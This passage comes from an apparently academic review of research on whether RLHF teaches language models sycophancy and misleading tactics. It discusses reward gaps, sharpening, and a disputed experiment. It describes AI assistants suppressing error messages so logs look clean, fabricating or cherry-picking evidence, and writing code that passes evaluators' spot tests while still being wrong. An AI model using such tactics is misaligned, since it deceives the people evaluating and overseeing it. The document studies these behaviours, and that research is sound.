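The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic replies rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. This is a fair but not very demanding test of the effect's direction, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the replies. A version of Llama 3 trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, but this result comes from a single pair of models, without a comparison run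 on a different reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if it would not have increased anyway. If the reward gap is constant, the penalty equals the gap. They prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. They did not train a model this way. Doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under strong optimization might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing.

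The correction also keeps a tactic at its base rate rather than reducing it, so an assistant that learned to flatter from its demonstrations would still flatter as often as before.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how evaluators form preferences when they want the right thing but can't see everything the model did. An evaluator sees a log or a final answer, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever option looks better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited data it learns how good the model's behaviour looks to the evaluator.

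The main example in "When Your AIs Deceive You" is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed CUDA installation may leave no trace in the log. An evaluator who finds no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never tried it. Suppose the evaluator values a visible failure at −5, no attempt at 0, and a hidden failure at −6, because it is harder to repair. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure 10 percent likely will rate the silent log −0.6. Hiding the error therefore earns a better rating than showing it, although the actual result is worse. Showing the error would earn the better rating only if the evaluator thought a hidden failure more than about 83 percent likely.

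Lang and colleagues consider cases where the truly best behaviour does not look best to the evaluator, and the best-looking behaviour is not truly best. They prove that moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one must raise the evaluator's average overestimation, lower the average underestimation, or both. The amount by which any behaviour looks better than it is equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, and this difference grows because the move improves how the behaviour looks while making it worse.

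The two possibilities correspond to two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the model does something, such as suppressing error messages, that improves its apparent performance by making the evaluator overestimate it more. In overjustification, the model does something that makes the evaluator underestimate it less but worsens its actual performance. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful installation normally produces no message, so a suspicious evaluator may think the assistant skipped the step. The assistant therefore learns to print a long log, even though the evaluator would rather not read it.

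Only deceptive inflation is a manipulative tactic in the sense used here, because suppressing errors makes a log look clean whether or not the installation worked. The long log wins approval by showing that the installation succeeded, so it is honest, though longer than necessary. An increase in citations or detail after RLHF could be either kind of failure, and to tell which, one has to check whether the details are real.

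In small simulations, the point at which the assistant switched from hiding errors to reporting them matched the theory. Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm exact information about what the evaluator saw and believed. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four cases, and the informed version produced the right behaviour in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the evaluator's preferences did not contain enough information to determine the right behaviour.

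The modeled evaluator has consistent preferences and provides unlimited comparisons, so real raters are likely to do worse. But the modeled evaluator also doesn't know how the assistant tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew this exactly would discount the clean logs and, on average, would not be fooled. A tactic should therefore earn the most reward before evaluators have learned to expect it. The result extends to DPO.

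The theorem describes the best-looking behaviour, but it includes no starting model or KL penalty, so it cannot show whether an assistant that has never suppressed an error message would learn to do so.

### Can optimization produce a tactic that the model lacked?

In the ideal solution, an answer with zero probability in the starting model keeps zero probability. This rarely applies, because language models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero. The main question is how rare a tactic can be in the starting model and still become common through optimization.

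Rare tactics are harder to reinforce than the formula suggests. The ideal solution takes every possible answer into account, but a training run learns only from the answers the model writes. If the run samples 100,000 answers, a one-in-a-million tactic has about a 10 percent chance of appearing even once, and the reward can't reinforce it unless it appears.

A model can still learn a rare tactic in small steps if each part of the tactic raises the reward by itself. Suppose a convincing fabricated study needs a named institution, a precise figure and a quotation. Each appears in 1 percent of answers, independently of the others, so all three appear together once in a million. A sample of 10,000 answers will almost certainly not include the complete fabrication, but it will include each part about 100 times. If each part adds one point of reward, then with β at 0.25 the frequency of each rises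 to 36 percent. All three now appear together in about 4.5 percent of answers, or 450 times in 10,000, and training can start to reward the combination as well.

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically why intermediate stages matter. As optimization gets stronger, a tactic's frequency changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the tactic and the reward under the current model, not the original one. A tactic that didn't raise the reward when the original model's arguments were clumsy may raise it substantially once the arguments are fluent. But if the parts of a tactic don't raise the reward until all of them are present, optimization can't build the tactic in stages this way.

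Repeated rounds of training can make a tactic even more frequent. If developers start each round from the model the previous round produced, each round adds another gap/β to the tactic's log-odds. With a gap of 1 and β at 0.5, a 1 percent tactic rises to 7 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and 80 percent after three. A one-in-a-million tactic passes 50 percent in the seventh round. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures only the distance from the latest starting model.

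Something similar happens if a model trains on its own best answers. Suppose that it samples 16 answers to each prompt, learns to reproduce the one with the highest reward, and repeats the process, and that answers using the tactic always score higher than those without it. A tactic that starts in 1 percent of answers reaches 15 percent after one round and 92 percent after two. A tactic that starts in one answer in a million reaches 65 percent after five rounds. These figures assume that the model learns perfectly and that the first round has enough prompts for the tactic to appear, which would be around 60,000 for the rarer tactic.

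One experiment suggests that it matters whether each round of training continues from the updated model or restarts from the original. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) had small models solve mathematics problems and kept the correct solutions for training. They repeated this over several rounds, each time training the original model on the new solutions. The models shifted only mildly towards a single style of solution, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made them switch almost entirely. The researchers think restarting from the original model is the likely reason, though they did not test this separately.

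### The dispute over sharpening

Researchers have been arguing since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. One side supports the sharpening hypothesis. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes this as the view that training after the base stage concentrates probability on outputs that were already plausible under the base model, without adding fundamentally new behaviour.

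In its strictest form, sharpening needs no outside reward. It raises each answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results. With only two possible answers, at 99 and 1 percent, squaring would cut the rarer one to 0.01 percent, whereas a reward that favours it would make it more common. But a tactic is a class of answers, and a rare class can grow under sharpening if its probability is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose one answer with the tactic has a probability of 1 percent, and 990 answers without it have 0.1 percent each. Squaring raises the tactic's probability to about 9 percent, and cubing raises it to about 50 percent. A rare tactic can therefore become common without being rewarded, which is another reason to measure the reward gap independently.

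The best-known evidence for the sharpening side comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart in 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the 256-attempt score fell.

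Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for nearly all of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, improved scores at every number of attempts. If the same is true of rhetoric, a tactic that is really new to a model more likely came from another assistant's demonstrations than from a reward.

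A small experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) reproduced the crossover on a 14-billion-parameter model, with the base model ahead at 64 attempts. Pass@k can miss very rare behavior, however. With 1,024 attempts, there is a 64 percent chance of seeing something a model does once in a thousand answers, but only a 0.1 percent chance of seeing something it does once in a million. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also cautions that better scores over many attempts would not prove that a model had found strategies outside its original distribution.

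Zhao and colleagues could observe selection more directly because they knew what was in their models' pretraining data. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text that included three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format. Two sets used different styles of code and the third used ordinary language. They then rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems. In nearly every case, the model converged on one format and stopped using the others, often within a single pass through the problems.

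Models did not always converge on their most common initial format. One small model began with 62 percent of its solutions in one code style and 28 percent in another, and ended up using the 28 percent style almost exclusively. The selection account predicts this result, since that style was more accurate. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the 62 percent style in the pretraining text, the model converged on that style instead, even though it was less accurate and the initial mix of formats was about the same. Overall accuracy then fell. A larger model converged on ordinary language, which was initially its rarest format and was not its most accurate.

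These two results fit poorly with a simple version of the selection account, because the initial reward gap predicted a different outcome. In the larger model, the gap may have changed during training as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The smaller model's loss of accuracy looks more like a failure of the optimizer, as Zhao and colleagues describe it. A researcher who measures reward gaps only before training should therefore expect some wrong predictions.

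The effect of the KL penalty is also less regular than the formula implies. Zhao and colleagues found that a tenfold larger penalty preserved some of the ordinary-language solutions without lowering the single-attempt score much. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small penalty left the single-attempt score about the same but greatly lowered the score for 128 attempts.

Other studies report that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can do. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports that the ProRL study found this with longer training. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained for three rounds to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. It also solved some prompts it had previously failed. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, though, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed many more to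 catch up.

The two sides may be describing different cases. The study of image models found sharpening early in training and new abilities later, on different skills of the same model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work showing that base models already check their own reasoning and backtrack, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. A persuasive tactic could become more frequent in the same way, if an assistant that could already write like a salesman learns to do so when a user hesitates.

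Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, and none of these experiments measured persuasion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training can't get past the base model's limits on the hardest problems, because the model never produces a correct attempt to learn from. A reward model, however, gives every answer a score, and a half-convincing fabrication will usually score a little better than an unconvincing one. Training for approval may therefore reward intermediate steps that a pass-or-fail test would not, which would make a rare or new tactic easier to build up than the ability to solve a new kind of problem.

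## What raters and reward models favour

The optimization account can explain a tactic only if responses that use it earn more reward than responses that don't. Researchers have measured this reward gap for flattery, vagueness, jargon, certain words and one grammatical construction. Most of the gaps are small, and several don't match the habits that models developed.

### Three ways to measure a reward gap

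The first method compares chosen with rejected answers in an existing preference dataset. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer flatters the user, and judges chose the flattering answer in 600 of them. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithm, 0.41, estimates the reward gap between flattering and non-flattering answers. These are real judgments of the kind developers train on, but the flattering answers may also have been longer or better informed. A regression can adjust for such differences only if they have been measured.

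A minimal pair avoids much of this problem. It consists of two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature, so the difference in their reward model scores measures that feature's effect. In practice, it's hard to change only one feature. Adding praise makes an answer longer, and a language model asked to insert jargon may also tidy the sentences.

Researchers can also show people two versions and ask which they prefer. This is the only way to find out whether people prefer the versions a reward model scores higher, but it takes many ratings. If people prefer one version 52 percent of the time, a study needs about 4,900 independent choices for an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference.

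The optimizer responds to the score of the whole answer. If flattering answers tend to be longer and the reward model favours length, flattery will spread even if the praise itself adds nothing to the score. The unadjusted comparison therefore better predicts whether a tactic will spread, while a minimal pair helps a developer decide what to correct in the reward.

### Agreement and flattery

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a logistic regression used these comparisons to predict the workers' choices. It was right for 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as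 a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer was preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, or roughly 0.24 in log-odds from an even chance.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure overstates the reward model's preference for agreement, because the bare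 corrections gave no details, while each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Neither kind of correction was selected this way.

Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's mistake, so their errors suggest that they found the wrong answer convincing. The result doesn't show whether people enjoy hearing their own mistakes confirmed.

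Because agreeing with a user can be correct, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third.

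The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points in the same datasets. Chatbot Arena raters strongly rewarded agreement that Community Alignment raters slightly penalized, so the margin depends on who judges and what they are asked to do.

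These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery. However, a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to score agreement itself highly, and so favour agreement with false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the data.

### When reward models exaggerate people's tastes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models make this kind of error with other features. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To make each minimal pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, reduces the chance that a reward model is reacting to GPT-4o's editing.

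Four open reward models scored 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people, so they still penalized jargon slightly, but less than people did. They preferred the vaguer version about 61 percent of the time, far more often than the human judges did. Vagueness here is close to the weasel words and empty rhetoric described earlier. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

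For sycophancy, by contrast, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. But the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6 percent of the pairs, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, so they had learned little about when people welcome agreement. General-purpose models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the agreeable version roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore create a reward gap for flattery that human raters would not have produced.

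Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the data used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used lists, it was the preferred answer 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for jargon. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. The training answers with jargon probably had other merits, and the reward models learned to favour the jargon as well. Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

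Changing the preference data also changed the gap, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on up to 1,000 extra pairs per feature, in which the rejected answer contained the unwanted feature. The preference for jargon fell by about 26 percentage points and for vagueness by about 30. The preference for sycophancy fell by only 8, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

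### The rise of "rather than"

A gap matters to the optimization account only if models then use the rewarded feature more. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) examined both the gap and models' use of the feature for the construction "X rather than Y". Its rate rose from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 4,744 computational linguistics papers from 2019 to 0.993 in 1,821 papers from 2026, many of which were probably written with help from language models. When GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, wrote papers from real titles and abstracts, the rate was about 2 per 1,000 words.

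Most uses are legitimate, since writers often need to contrast two options. But some reject a straw man, such as the claim that a method gives accurate results rather than inaccurate ones. Two coders judged a sample of uses from 2026 without knowing which ones had annoyed one of the researchers. On average, they classified 34 percent of the annoying uses as straw men and 18 percent of the others. The coders often disagreed, and the sample deliberately included many annoying uses, so these figures don't show how common straw men are overall.

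Zamaraeva and colleagues next tested whether raters favour such constructions in four preference datasets. The table gives each construction's rate per 1,000 words in the papers, followed by the factor by which its presence multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen, adjusted for length. A factor above 1 means raters favoured it.

| Construction | 2019 | 2026 | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
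|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the model judges did. Even these modest preferences could make the construction much more common. HelpSteer3's factor of 1.24 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.22, which would multiply the construction's odds by seven if β were about 0.11.

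The other rows fit this explanation less well. "Not only X but Y" was preferred in all four datasets but became only about 50 percent more common. "Instead of" became rarer, even though HelpSteer3's raters liked it more than "rather than". The datasets consist of general assistant tasks and are not the private data used to train the commercial models, so a mismatch with academic papers isn't decisive. The answers may also have differed in ways other than length.

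Zamaraeva and colleagues came closer to isolating the construction with a deletion test. They took 424 sentences from papers, deleted the "rather than Y" clause from each, and scored both versions with four open reward models. The full sentence scored higher in 76 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Because deletion also removes words and content, they added a control version that replaced the clause with one of the same length but without any contrast.

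On average, the control clause raised reward by 54 to 70 percent as much as the original clause did, so much of the apparent preference was for more text. But the original scored higher than the control in 67 to 71 percent of cases. This advantage could come from the contrast or from the content of the rejected alternative, and one control per sentence can't separate the two. All four reward models also belong to one family. For three of them, the original clause raised reward more in sentences that annoyed one of the two annotators than in other sentences, even after adjusting for length.

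Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model from each stage of post-training. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each checkpoint write papers from the same 100 titles and abstracts. The drafts contained 23 uses of "rather than" after SFT, 21 after DPO and 26 in the final model. DPO did not make the phrase more common, even though Tülu 3's preference data slightly favour it.

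How much this counts against the optimization account depends on how large an effect we should expect. The factor of 1.09 in the Tülu 3 data is a gap of only 0.09. That gap would multiply the odds by about 2.4 at a β of 0.1, which should have been noticeable even in a sample this small, but by only 1.2 at a β of 0.5, which would not have been. The SFT version also used the construction about ten times as often when the abstract came from a 2026 paper as when it came from a 2019 one. The model may have been copying the style of its prompt, although the topics differed too.

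Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of training on pairwise preferences. On their view, rejecting a stronger or cruder claim makes a single answer look careful and honest, and raters reward it without seeing how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper. In support, they show that models from 2023 had 15 percent higher odds of using "rather than" when randomly assigned an instruction to be honest than when assigned one to be helpful. The instruction caused this difference, but the comparison involved no training.

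They attribute the difference from Tülu 3 to the preference data and objectives of commercial models. That may be right, but the conjecture now depends on data that outsiders can't inspect. It also has difficulty explaining GPT-4o, a commercial assistant that used "rather than" no more often than writers did in 2019. If preference training is the cause, the data or the strength of optimization must have changed after 2024.

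### Overused words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of almost 10,000 medical abstracts to continue. One version was the base model, and the other had been further trained as an assistant. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

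The assistant therefore didn't get its vocabulary by matching the frequencies in medical abstracts. But its training included both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people favour these words. They recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them from Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant chose between pairs of similar abstracts of about 100 words, with one abstract in each pair containing more of the overused words. Of the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers removed careless responses, 52.4 percent favoured the version with more of the words.

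Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences among participants and abstracts. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead over an even split is only about 1.5 standard errors. This suggests a small preference but doesn't establish one.

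The result for "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, was also the opposite of what was expected. Participants preferred the wordier version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had begun to do. If so, raters recruited after a word becomes notorious can't show whether earlier raters favoured it when the model was trained.

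### Why a positive gap is not enough

Even a well-measured gap does not guarantee that a tactic will spread, because the outcome also depends on the base rate, the strength of optimization and what else the reward model favours. Sharma and colleagues saw the effect of these other preferences when they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers grew, the assistant became less likely to give in to a user's wrong guess or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, even though the same reward model sometimes preferred sycophantic answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, repetition of the poetry mistakes increased, as did biased feedback on texts that the user liked or disliked.

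Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for best-of-N sampling that helps explain such mixed results. Each answer's weight is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than it does, raised to the power N − 1. The tactic becomes more common only if answers that use it have a higher average weight than those that don't. With 32 samples, an answer at the 99th percentile has about 19 times the weight of one at the 90th, so a few excellent truthful answers can outweigh many good flattering ones.

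Sharpening can also spread a tactic without any reward, which the optimization account can't explain. The studies above measured no gap for many of the tactics people worry about most, including fabricated evidence and paltering.

### Human habits passed on through judgment

The optimization and imitation accounts overlap. Suppose a rater likes "underscore" because the articles she admires use it. A model that learns the word from her choices has picked up a human habit, just as it would have by training on those articles.

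Juzek and Ward list several possible reasons why raters favour the overused words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of these words were already becoming more common before language models, so the models may have accelerated an ordinary change in the language. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' dialects of English, but follow-up work hasn't confirmed this. Raters may also skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as signs of quality. In the first two cases, the reward passes on the way a group of people already writes. In the third, the preference comes from the working conditions, and the same people might not write that way or enjoy reading it in their free time.

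Model judges also make it harder to separate optimization from imitation. When GPT-4o chooses between answers, its preferences come from its own training, which used both human text and human ratings. A student model rewarded according to those choices can therefore pick up preferences that GPT-4o learned by imitating human text.

The two routes still differ, because a model can learn from text how often people do something, while a comparison between two answers records only which one is better. A rater cannot use it to indicate that one such contrast is welcome but eight are too many. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' sample, the two annotators were annoyed by only 8 and 12 percent of the uses in 2026 papers. But the average paper contained about eight uses, and the researchers estimate that roughly half of the papers contained at least one that would annoy a given annotator.

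## An experiment on human evaluators and the dispute over it

Preference data can show what a reward favours, but not whether training on that reward leads people to accept more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers. Other researchers often cite the results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but a team that reran part of the experiment disputes this.

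### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong answer. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

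Each model first learned from demonstrations. For the reading task, Llama-2-7B imitated 531 debate arguments from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023). For the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open model specialized in code, imitated the reference solutions in APPS.

Wen and colleagues then trained the models with PPO, using two rewards for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from a task-specific model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had gathered for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The other came from a general model trained on 38,716 comparisons of assistants' answers on Chatbot Arena.

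In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing these two tests correlated with human evaluators' judgments at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the human judgments at only 0.49.

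People made the final judgments. On the reading task, 35 evaluators recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question. They could search the passage in that time but not read it all, which would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

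### What the evaluators approved

RLHF raised approval in all three settings but barely improved correctness in any of them. The table shows the change in approval in percentage points and two error measures before and after RLHF. Evaluation errors are the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

| Setting | Approval | Evaluation errors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
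| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Each rate is based on roughly 100 questions, because most of the sample was balanced between right and wrong outputs.

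Error rates rose for 71 percent of the evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general reward and 90 percent in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results either. The programming result is statistically weaker because it depends on only 10 people. The evaluators also tried at least as hard after RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540.

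### Tactics before and after RLHF

After RLHF, the reading model's cherry-picked evidence became more convincing, as did its fabrications. In one example, the model had to decide whether the Belphins, who rule Earth in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both before and after RLHF, it wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. An evaluator of the pre-RLHF answer objected that the quotation didn't rule out robots. The evaluator of the post-RLHF answer wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed.

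The arguments also became more coherent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes defended one option at the start and the other by the end. Afterwards, it kept to one option, and its logical errors were harder to spot. Not all of this is manipulative, since an honest writer who improved would also contradict herself less.

Wen and colleagues give examples of these changes but don't count how often the model used each tactic. We therefore don't know whether it fabricated evidence more often after RLHF or only more skilfully.

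Some of the evidence described as fabricated may not have been invented, either. The quotation in the earlier open-access example attributes its figures to a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan, who did publish a study of the economic benefits of open access that year. The model may have recalled real text from pretraining and used it to support a conclusion the text doesn't establish, which would be closer to cherry-picking than to fabrication.

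In the programming task, the incorrect programs the model wrote before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, while those it wrote afterwards could pass all three to five tests an evaluator tried. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branching paths, and they contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

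One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Evaluators noticed that the earlier program looked back at previous customers without checking that there were any. The later program was also wrong, but it included such checks and passed all five of an evaluator's tests.

### A control trained on correctness

To find out whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards.

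This supports the optimization account, because reinforcement learning alone did not make wrong answers nearly as convincing. It also counts against sharpening as the main cause, since sharpening could occur under either reward.

However, the reading control changed two things. The new reward depended on the truth and no longer on the argument, so training did not push the model to write better arguments. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure, an answer Wen and colleagues counted as disapproval. The control therefore can't show what would happen if the reward favoured arguments that were both correct and well written.

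### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published at the same conference a year after the original, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the experiment. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but object that the code withheld information that any sensible training setup would provide.

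During PPO, both reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument. Without the passage, they had no way to check whether a quotation was real or the answer was right. The task-specific reward model had also learned from the human verdicts without the passages, so it could learn which arguments resembled those people had approved, but had little basis for learning which were true.

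The model that wrote the arguments was also missing most of the passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can handle 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and found that about 86 to 88 percent did not.

A model that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed on the others would score only 56 or 57 percent, unless the wording of the options gave some answers away. The original model started at about 52 percent. Honest reading could therefore have raised its score by only about five points, and a reward model without access to the passage would not have reliably detected even that improvement.

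Chandna and colleagues found another problem when they reran the original code. About 98 percent of their trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5 percent of the time. A model that gives the same letter regardless of the question can increase its reward only by improving its argument.

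This resembles consultancy, a setup in which a single expert defends a randomly assigned answer. Michael and colleagues designed it to represent a worst case of RLHF, and the reading experiment may have created something similar by accident.

### What the rerun found

Using the original setup and the general reward, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the basic training result that the reward went up while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to 50 percent.

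To isolate the effect of the missing passage, they withheld it again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing passage. The change of model or prompts must also have mattered, but they did not test these separately.

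Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also too narrow to settle the dispute. A model whose accuracy remains at chance may be learning to write more persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. In the original experiment, correctness barely changed while human evaluators' false positive rate rose by more than 20 points. The ablation could have had a similar effect on evaluators without showing the pattern Chandna and colleagues were looking for.

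The new prompts might also have discouraged fabrication. According to the longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they described a system for marking quotations that matched the passage exactly and told the reward model not to trust any others. So besides restoring the missing text, the corrected run added instructions aimed at one of the main tactics seen in the original experiment.

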